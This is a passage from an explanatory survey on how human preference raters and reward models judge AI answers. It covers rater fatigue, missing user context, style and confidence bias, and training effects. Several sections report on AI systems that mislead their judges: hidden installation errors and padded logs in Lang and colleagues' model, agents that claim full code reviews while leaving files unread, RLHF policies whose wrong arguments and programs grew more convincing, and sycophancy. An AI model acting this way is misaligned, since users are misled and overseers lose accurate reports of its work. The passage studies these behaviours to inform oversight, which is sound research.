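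Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, reports similar complaints, along with unexplained dismissals. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the job's problems. These accounts suggest that tired or anxious raters probably choose the worse answer at times, but none measures how often this happens or how large the errors are.

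Quality control can add its own bias when it rewards agreement. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) hired outsiders to judge what conversations revealed about the strangers who had them. After a pilot with five annotators, the researchers checked how each one's labels were distributed and how well the annotators agreed with one another, then kept three. Those three reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Checks like this catch people who click at random, but they can also penalise a careful rater who is right when most others are wrong.

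With the baker's plan, suppose that 60% of raters skip the arithmetic and choose the praise, while 40% choose the warning. A rater who always does the arithmetic will choose the warning and agree with a randomly chosen colleague 40% of the time. A rater who always chooses the praise will agree 60% of the time. If the company drops raters with low agreement, it will lose the one who did the arithmetic. Raters who know about the rule can also protect their jobs by choosing what they expect others to choose.

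### Why shared errors pass agreement checks

Raters who all make the same mistake will look reliable in an agreement check. If rested raters choose a soothing answer and its alternative equally often, two of them picked at random will agree half the time. If a long shift makes everyone more inclined towards the soothing answer, so that 80% choose it, the chance of agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Measured agreement improves, although the raters have become less able to see what is good about the other answer.

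Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for this kind of error. They define a rater's state as mood, attention and self-control at the moment of judging, as opposed to lasting traits such as age or culture. If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the chance of choosing a certain answer by δ in each, that answer's overall share shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but does not remove the shift.

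Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of distressing material may also stray together. Statisticians describe the cost of such clustering with the design effect,

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of raters in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would provide the same precision. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are worth about 48. The correlation does not change the size of the bias. It makes the developer's estimate much less certain than the number of raters suggests.

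These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured ρ for preference raters. Most of the evidence that data work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers spend their days viewing violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain could affect preference labels if workers move between moderation and preference rating, or if the requests concern abuse or suicide. They predict that strained raters will favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation.

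A developer could test the hypothesis by checking whether a rater's choices drift during a session, or whether many raters' choices shift together after a vendor changes its policy. If choices stay stable once the developer controls for topic, model and guidelines, the hypothesis loses support. The most direct test is to compare each rater's choices with the amount of distressing material they have seen, but outsiders cannot run it because only the companies have those records.

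Shared ignorance can lead raters to agree on the wrong answer, just as shared strain can, and is probably more common. If no rater knows that a particular state forbids using the deposit as rent, all of them may confidently prefer a response that says it's allowed. Agreement checks separate careful raters from careless ones only when the careful ones have what they need to get the answer right.

### The case for hired raters

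Developers have good reasons besides cost to keep hiring outsiders. Many users ask because they don't know the subject, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake in the answer. An accountant would see at once that the baker's shop loses money. The research that Chouldechova and Mease review supports paying for this kind of knowledge. In one study, specialists gave better judgments on programming and biomedical searches than generalists, who gave too much weight to prominent keywords. In another, outsiders who were experts in a topic agreed with the person who had posed it more than non-experts did.

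Hired raters can also work to a common standard. A developer can give them written guidelines, discuss doubtful cases with them and ask for a second opinion, none of which is practical with people who vote once and leave. The developer can also choose who takes part, as Community Alignment did by recruiting in five countries. People who volunteer their own requests may be a poor sample. The queries that assessors gave Chouldechova and Mease had about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google searches in the United States. Some volunteers would also leave during a long study, and the study would lose the knowledge behind their queries.

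Some requests affect people other than the user. Someone who wants help tracking a former partner's movements would rate a refusal low and full instructions high. OpenAI screened its contractors partly for their ability to recognise harmful answers, a task that cannot be left to the person asking for them. This argument for outside raters is based on the interests of third parties, so it holds even when users are the best judges of their own interests.

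A stranger also doesn't share the baker's excitement, but this helps only if the rater has time to do the multiplication and a reason to care about the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena visitors and HH-RLHF crowdworkers both lean towards agreeable answers, which suggests that distance from the asker alone does not remove that preference.

Outsiders are therefore better judges of an answer when it depends on general knowledge or on harm to others, while requesters are better judges when it depends on their own circumstances. Many requests involve both. An experienced tenancy lawyer would judge the tenant's two answers better than most raters, and probably better than the tenant, but would still want to read the lease.

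## What raters cannot see

Raters can lack facts about the user's situation, such as the lease, the user's purpose and what the user already knows. They can also lack facts about the work behind an answer. Suppose an assistant writes that it has checked the state's rules on deposits. The rater may have no way to tell whether it opened the right web page, or any page at all. The tenant could supply the lease if asked, but the rater would need a record of what the assistant did to know whether it checked the rules.

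### Requests that leave out the user's situation

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied how judgments change when raters learn more about the person asking. They drew 3,580 requests from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. GPT-4o classed 76% of them as open to many different detailed answers and 18% as missing essential information, as when someone asks about the best team in "the league" without saying which league.

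Three language models then wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a request asking whether coffee is good for you, one question was whether the user has high blood pressure. All three models labelled 1,881 of the requests as needing context, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three rated important, about nine per request. They also asked 251 people to check the material for 154 requests. By majority vote, these people judged that about 76% of the questions were important, about 90% of the answer sets were realistic, and about 75% of the answer sets were complete. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, which gave every request an invented user with consistent answers.

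People and LLM judges compared answers from three pairs of models, with or without the invented user's details. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of judges who sided with the majority. Adding the details raised agreement by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among LLM judges and 3 to 9 among people, although only the largest of the six increases among people was statistically significant. Judges also became 5 to 7 points less likely to justify their choices by surface qualities such as style and length. Part of the change may come from the procedure, because people who saw the details had to check each answer against every detail before choosing.

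Context sometimes changed which model won. LLM judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without context, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when they were given it, even though neither model had received the context when it wrote its answers. People favoured Gemini in both cases, by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% with it. They preferred GPT-4o only when the models had received the context too. The human results are therefore better evidence that models differ in how well they adapt to a known user than that context alone changes which model people prefer.

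A model that knows nothing about the user still has to write for some kind of reader. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant the answers GPT-4o gave without context about the user were to different kinds of people. By its ratings, the answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also suited Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults better than others. When people rated answers to 75 of the requests, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the finding on income is weak.

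A rater will not notice that an answer assumes a typical user if the rater pictures the same user. If most raters imagine a healthy coffee drinker, they will tend to prefer the answer that suits one. A user with high blood pressure then receives an answer that training has fitted to healthy users.

### Disagreement that a reward model treats as noise

Raters who picture different users may choose different answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Among pairs where at least one annotator saw more than a slight difference, annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these divided pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have more than one reason.

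| Class | Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
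| Errors | Mistakes and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

Underspecified requests account for about a fifth of the divided pairs. Missing facts about the user probably also contribute to some disagreements over style, since the right level of complexity depends on what the user knows and the right length depends partly on how much time they have.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent disagreement that arises because raters picture different situations, since the fitted gap between two answers' scores depends only on how many raters chose each one. Suppose 60 of 100 raters assume the lease lets the deposit cover the last month's rent and choose answer A, while the other 40 assume the lease forbids it and choose answer B. The model treats the 40 choices as random, although anyone who knew which lease each rater had in mind could have predicted them. Developers often keep only the majority's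 choice for each pair, which removes the 40 choices from the data.

A reward model might still give smaller reward gaps to pairs of answers that divided raters than to pairs they agreed on, which a developer could use as a warning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation of divided from agreed pairs scores 1. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The researchers then trained models to predict a spread of rewards for each answer as well as an average. These scored between 0.58 and 0.65, and the best of them were as good as ordinary models at predicting which answer people preferred. A developer can treat a wide spread as a sign that a request needs more context, but the spread doesn't supply that context, such as which lease the tenant signed.

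Asking the tenant would reveal it, but some judges penalise answers that ask. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge scoring answers to underspecified requests gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to those that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification. A judge with this preference would mark answer B down for its question about the lease, which may be the most useful part of the answer.

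### How good the work looks

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) provide a mathematical model of a rater who cannot see all of the work. Let s be everything that happens while an assistant carries out a task, and let G(s) be its true value. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file or a final message. From o, the rater forms a belief B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might have produced it. The work then looks as good as its expected value under that belief:

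G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′).

The rater chooses between two pieces of work according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the reward. If the developer assumes that the rater saw everything, then with enough comparisons the reward model will learn G_obs, up to a constant. Training will therefore push the policy toward the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. A policy with the highest J, the average G, would serve the user better. The same result holds for DPO.

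The model describes idealized raters who know what they value, weigh probabilities correctly and are no more likely to choose an answer because it sounds confident. Real raters can also miss mistakes in text they see in full. The model leaves out what happens to the user after the interaction, as *RLHS* (2025) points out.

### Hidden failures and padded successes

Lang and colleagues illustrate the model with an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages or print a long log. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to the user and a failed one 0. When the log contains no message, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance the installation worked, and so values that outcome at 0.8 × 10 = 8. A long log proves that the installation worked, but its clutter reduces the value to the user by 1.

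| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, disclosed | An error message | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, undisclosed | No message | 0 | 8 |
| Success, plain | No message | 10 | 8 |
| Success, padded with proof | A long log | 9 | 9 |

When the installation fails, hiding the error looks better to raters than reporting it, by 8 to 0. When it works, the padded log looks better to them than the plain one, by 9 to 8, although the user would prefer the plain one.

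Lang and colleagues call these two faults deceptive inflation and overjustification, and define them by the rater's errors, without requiring any intent from the model. The overestimation error is the amount by which work looks better to the rater than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Each is zero when the rater errs in the other direction or not at all. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another policy, if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower, meaning that it relieves the rater's doubts but serves the user less well.

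Suppose that half of all installations fail. A policy that reports failures and gives plain logs for successes has a true average value of 5, but the rater values it at 4, never overestimating its work and underestimating it by 1 on average. The policy that raters favour hides failures and pads successes. Its true average value is 4.5, but the rater values it at 8.5. Its average overestimation error is 4 and its underestimation error is 0, so it shows both faults relative to the first policy.

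The paper proves a theorem about training that finds a policy with the highest possible J_obs, assuming that a given course of events always produces the same observation. If that policy does not also have the highest J, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that has the highest J but not the highest J_obs.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy,

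average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J.

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for the trained policy, and the left-hand side must be too. The trained policy therefore has more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one. The theorem does not imply that training always goes wrong when raters see only part of the work. In one of the paper's examples, the rater overestimates the trained policy, but it is still the best one available.

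More suspicious raters would not solve the problem in the installation example. If the rater thinks silence means success with probability p, the rater values silence at 10p. Hiding a failure then earns a higher rating than reporting it whenever p is above 0, and padding a success earns a higher rating than leaving it plain whenever p is below 0.9. In practice, a hidden failure is often worse than a reported one because the user relies on the failed installation. If a hidden failure is worth −5, the rater values silence at 15p − 5, and hiding no longer earns a higher rating once p falls below one third. But the same suspicion makes plain successes look worse, so it increases the reward for padding.

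### What the rater's beliefs can reveal

Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about probabilities. For this rater, J_obs equals J, so the ratings of the policy as a whole contain no error. If an assistant fails half the time and always stays silent, the rater values a silent log at 5, the true average. This rates each hidden failure 5 points too high and each plain success 5 points too low, but the errors cancel out. Such a rater could score the policy correctly without reading any logs. Real raters cannot do this, partly because the policy changes during training. A belief that silence usually means success may be right for an early version and wrong for a later one that has learned to hide errors.

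A developer could instead leave the rater's beliefs as they are and correct for them. In the installation example, a developer who knew about the 80% belief could read the rating of a silent log as an equation:

0.8 × (value of a plain success) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = 8.

The equation holds if a plain success is worth 10 and a hidden failure 0, but also if they are worth 9 and 4, or 8 and 8. More ratings of silent logs would not help, because the rater only judges the mixture. If the developer can assume that a hidden failure is worth the same as a reported one, which the rater scores at 0, then a plain success must be worth 10. The developer would then know that the plain log is better than the padded one the rater preferred.

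Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the rater's beliefs, the rater's choices determine the true values up to a constant and an ambiguity. This ambiguity consists of changes in value that would leave all of the rater's expectations the same. If there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In four simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attribute one to luck.

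Nobody can write down a real rater's probability for every course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes rewarded a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball. A developer who knew what they believed could count their approval in favour of grasping. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the available observations, combined in different proportions, can reproduce every possible combination of features. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features people use. They suggest approximating one from the internal representations of AI models, but leave testing to others.

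### Rating long agent tasks

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, does most of its work out of the rater's sight. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and recorded which files the agents read. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file it was supposed to review completely unread. In 80% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

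A rater who saw only the final report could not tell these runs apart from honest ones. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the habit may have arisen this way, since a report that admits a gap may earn a lower rating than one that claims to be complete. They add that OpenAI has attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. But they did not test the cause, and they suggest that the training tasks may instead have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, in which case training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. They made the review tasks demanding because easier ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so 68% is not a typical rate for agent work.

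Raters can judge agents more reliably when they have the full record and clear criteria. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged agents' runs using a rubric, the complete list of actions and the screenshots. When two of them judged the same run, they agreed 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent, about whether it had completed the task.

Annotators agree much less on where a run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators looked for the step that caused the failure in the same run. They chose the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also reports only moderate agreement about which steps contained errors. A developer who wants to reward good steps as well as good results would therefore have less reliable labels for the steps.

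Raters can be wrong even about the outcome. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that earlier annotators had passed as successful and rejected eight of them. In one, the task was to find an item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen one showing a mobile screenshot.

Careful reading also takes time. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) needed 8 to 12 minutes to review each agent run, roughly three or four times the shortest deadline that Google's contract raters described. They had particular trouble with runs in which the agent used the wrong tool but reached the right result by coincidence.

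People often check much less than this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work and relying on rules of thumb. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent to measure what such checking misses. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

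These participants could read all of the code but did not use that information. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A recent visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but not for long. They fixed the defect in 12 of the 24 tasks that came straight after such a failure, and in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues had few cases for this comparison, but it suggests that an agent whose errors rarely show will receive less scrutiny.

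In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that showed the agent's actions more clearly helped 12 participants find errors faster, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

An LLM judge can read a long record quickly and run its own checks, but it may stop checking too soon. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge with access to a database that an agent had worked on. Without a hint, the judge compared the agent's small table with the much larger real ones. When the researchers told it that the work was complete, it noticed that the agent seemed to have invented the data, but it skipped the comparison, called the concern minor and scored completeness at 95. An agent's own claim to have finished might have the same effect.

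## Wrong answers that convince raters

Raters sometimes have all the information they need but not enough time to use it. Suppose an assistant tells the baker that her shop will break even at 50 cakes a month, in a neat table with a bold total and a link to a guide on business costs. A rater could catch the mistake by dividing the $3,000 rent by the $40 the baker makes on each cake, which gives 75. But a rater with three minutes to compare two long answers may glance at the table without doing the division.

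An answer is correct if a full check would find no error in it. It looks correct to a judge who accepts it in the time available. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct, measures how often the second happens without the first. If c is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that judges accept, and f the false positive rate, then

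approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and judges accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60%. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, approval rises by 4 percentage points. If training instead makes wrong answers more convincing, so that judges accept 50% of them, approval rises by 5 points, but no user is better off. If 90% of the answers were already correct, the same increase in the acceptance of wrong answers would raise approval by only 1 point.

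### Length, formatting and a confident tone

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS estimated how much an answer's style influences visitors' votes on its site, Chatbot Arena. It extended the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the winner from differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, as well as from which models wrote the answers. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. If the unit is one standard deviation, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would beat an otherwise equal answer about 56% of the time.

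Removing the estimated effect of style dropped GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. A later analysis by Arena, the site's operator, used a language model to label the tone of the answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neither analysis can show that style caused the votes, because a longer answer may win by explaining more, as LMSYS acknowledges.

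In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

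Overall quality ratings from a separate group of crowdworkers correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but better answers may also sound more assured. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a request lowered the overall rating far more than getting a fact wrong did. A refusal is easier to spot than a factual error. The researchers' own labels are not an independent standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing. Even so, the results for the cautious answers are hard to explain unless tone influenced the crowdworkers' judgments of fact.

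Citations can win votes from people who never open them, though they should make an answer easier to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to assistants with web search. Voters favoured longer answers and answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much approval (coefficient 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285).

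Researchers judging answers about scientific literature behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they clearly prefer citations that support the claims, and that length has a coefficient of only 0.141 in their votes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found no significant preference for length after controlling for how much distinct content each answer had. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The questions and models differed from those in Search Arena, so expertise may not explain the whole contrast. But it makes sense that people who know a field and can open the sources depend less on how well supported an answer looks.

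### How reward models treat the same cues

A reward model can exaggerate the preferences in its training data. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as padding, list formatting, technical jargon or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and LLM judges. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Across the features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

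People therefore tended to slightly prefer the original answer when the rewrite added only padding or jargon. Lists were an exception, since both people and reward models liked them. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers in that data had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. A modest imbalance like this can teach a reward model to treat the feature as a sign of quality. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a significant format bias can arise even when less than 1% of the training data is biased.

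Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models treat expressions of doubt. Using questions with known answers, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the answers. A good judge would prefer a wrong answer that expresses doubt to a confident wrong one, because the doubt warns the user. All five models preferred the confident wrong answer. When the correct answer was the one that expressed doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

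Developers have tried to correct the older bias towards length and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct solutions of either similar or much greater length. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but often scored the correct solution higher when it was much longer. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, were more likely to score the wrong solution higher when the correct one was much longer.

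The researchers reduced these biases by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separated, for example, doubtful answers from confident ones, and subtracting it before the model computed a score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models barely changed, from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1%. A correction like this can make a reward model fairer to careful answers than the raters were. But the developer has to know which cue to remove, and the correction does not give the model a way to check whether the baker's total is right.

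### Training against judges with limited time

If raters can approve wrong answers, training on their approval might make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge answers a model wrote before and after RLHF, on reading and programming tasks with known solutions. The judges did not know which version of the model had written each answer.

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. For each passage, the model received a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. The researchers used Upwork to recruit 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Judges received the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Most people would need more than ten minutes to read the whole passage, so judges had to combine a quick search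 of the text with their impression of the argument. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. For both tasks, Wen and colleagues first trained a larger group of candidates and dropped those who did poor or careless work.

The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, which those people had made without a time limit. The other used a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, but approval did:

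| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. In the first reading run, judges ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the run, made more errors after training, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people. Reduced effort does not explain it either, since the programming judges spent an average of 558 seconds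 on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the original.

The arguments and programs suggest why judges did worse. Before training, the reading model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one argument, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree.

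After training, the programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, which wrong programs now often passed. One wrong program passed all four tests that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the full set. Developers might have trouble finding such programs automatically. A detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on these programs.

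To check whether the faulty rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. RLHF therefore did not have to make wrong answers more convincing, and the choice of reward made a large difference.

### A re-examination of the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They first reproduced the original training result for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models chose the same letter in about 98% of their answers, A in some runs and B in others, which suggested that they were not using the passages.

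The reward model never received the passage. Its input was the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could favour an argument that sounded right but could not check it against the text. The human judges in the final evaluation did have the passage. The policy received a shortened version, because the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions and found that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.

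The policy still had to choose an answer and argue for it. It had little opportunity to increase c, the share of correct answers in the approval formula, and the reward model could not have detected the improvement. The main way left to earn a higher reward was to make the arguments more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues say the original paper does not mention these features of the setup. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it. Readers therefore could not have worked out from the table what each model received.

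The critics then repaired the experiment. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2, which could not take in such long inputs, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model which quotations really came from the passage. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% with training, instead of staying near 50%. (Their appendix, which follows accuracy over the course of the run, gives a rise from 36% to 70%.)

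Because this comparison changes several things at once, the critics also kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the passages produced most of the improvement. But the critics defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and accuracy did not fall. Removing the text was therefore not enough to reproduce the original pattern with a newer model and different prompts, even though the critics attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. Their definition is also narrower than the original concern of Wen and colleagues, who objected to approval rising without better answers, which can happen when accuracy stays at chance.

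### What the critics did not repeat

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often judges would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. They did not rerun the reading experiment with the other reward model either, although it also lacked the passages. Each run used eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a limited academic budget.

The critics did not rerun the programming experiment. They found that the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They nevertheless said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The critique therefore weakens this result less than any other part of the original study, although the result comes from only ten judges and a reward based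 on two tests.

According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They argued that a person with a few minutes cannot check a long article, and that a reward model without the article imitates this situation. They pointed to earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the full text. They added that truncation is common in training software and may affect companies with less computing power. They also said they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. The critics answered that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

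The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the policy. Hired raters do judge long answers without reading every source, though most could search a passage for a quotation. But cutting the policy's input does not imitate any limit on the rater, and a company that wanted a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them.

The faulty setup resembles requests like the tenant's, where neither the assistant nor the rater has the lease. The rater may then prefer a confident argument to an honest statement that the answer depends on the lease. However, an assistant, unlike the reading model, can ask to see it.

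### The incentive and its size

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The incentive follows from the approval formula whenever judges accept some wrong answers and the policy can make such answers more convincing. But they dispute how much this incentive affects ordinary training when the policy could also earn approval by answering correctly.

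Their repaired run suggests that a model with the necessary information can improve a great deal by giving more correct answers. They report that the original model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards. Given the false positive rates for the Chatbot Arena reward, judges would accept about 22 wrong answers in every 100 before training and 35 afterwards. At 72% accuracy, they would accept about 20, even if the false positive rate were still 70%. Users would then encounter fewer accepted mistakes overall, although each would be harder to catch. These figures are only illustrative, because the original rates came from a selected set of questions and the repaired model's wrong answers might be more or less convincing.

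The critics add that production systems have already learned to mislead people, but through training on user feedback. They consider this importantly different from training on annotator feedback, so evidence from one does not establish the size of the effect in the other. For annotator feedback, the most useful next experiment would have people judge wrong answers from the repaired reading model, before and after training, with the same three-minute limit.

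## Whether raters favour flattery and agreement

Raters may approve of a wrong answer because it looks correct, or because it agrees with or praises the user, even though the rater is usually not that user. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user when the facts or the user's situation call for correction or doubt. To find out whether raters reward sycophancy, researchers first have to distinguish it from honest answers that happen to be pleasant.

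### Agreement, kindness and flattery

The baker's shop, which would lose $1,000 a month, provides an example of each kind of answer:

| Kind of answer | Example | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted agreement | She says that 50 cakes a month won't cover the rent, and the assistant confirms it | No |
| Politeness | The assistant thanks her for sharing the plan, then points out the shortfall | No |
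| Comfort | She says that leaving her job frightens her, and the assistant replies that most people would feel the same | No, unless the comfort replaces a warning she needs |
| Flattery | The assistant calls her a born entrepreneur after reading one page | Yes, even if it also corrects her figures |
| Inappropriate agreement | She says that 50 cakes will cover the rent, and the assistant agrees | Yes |

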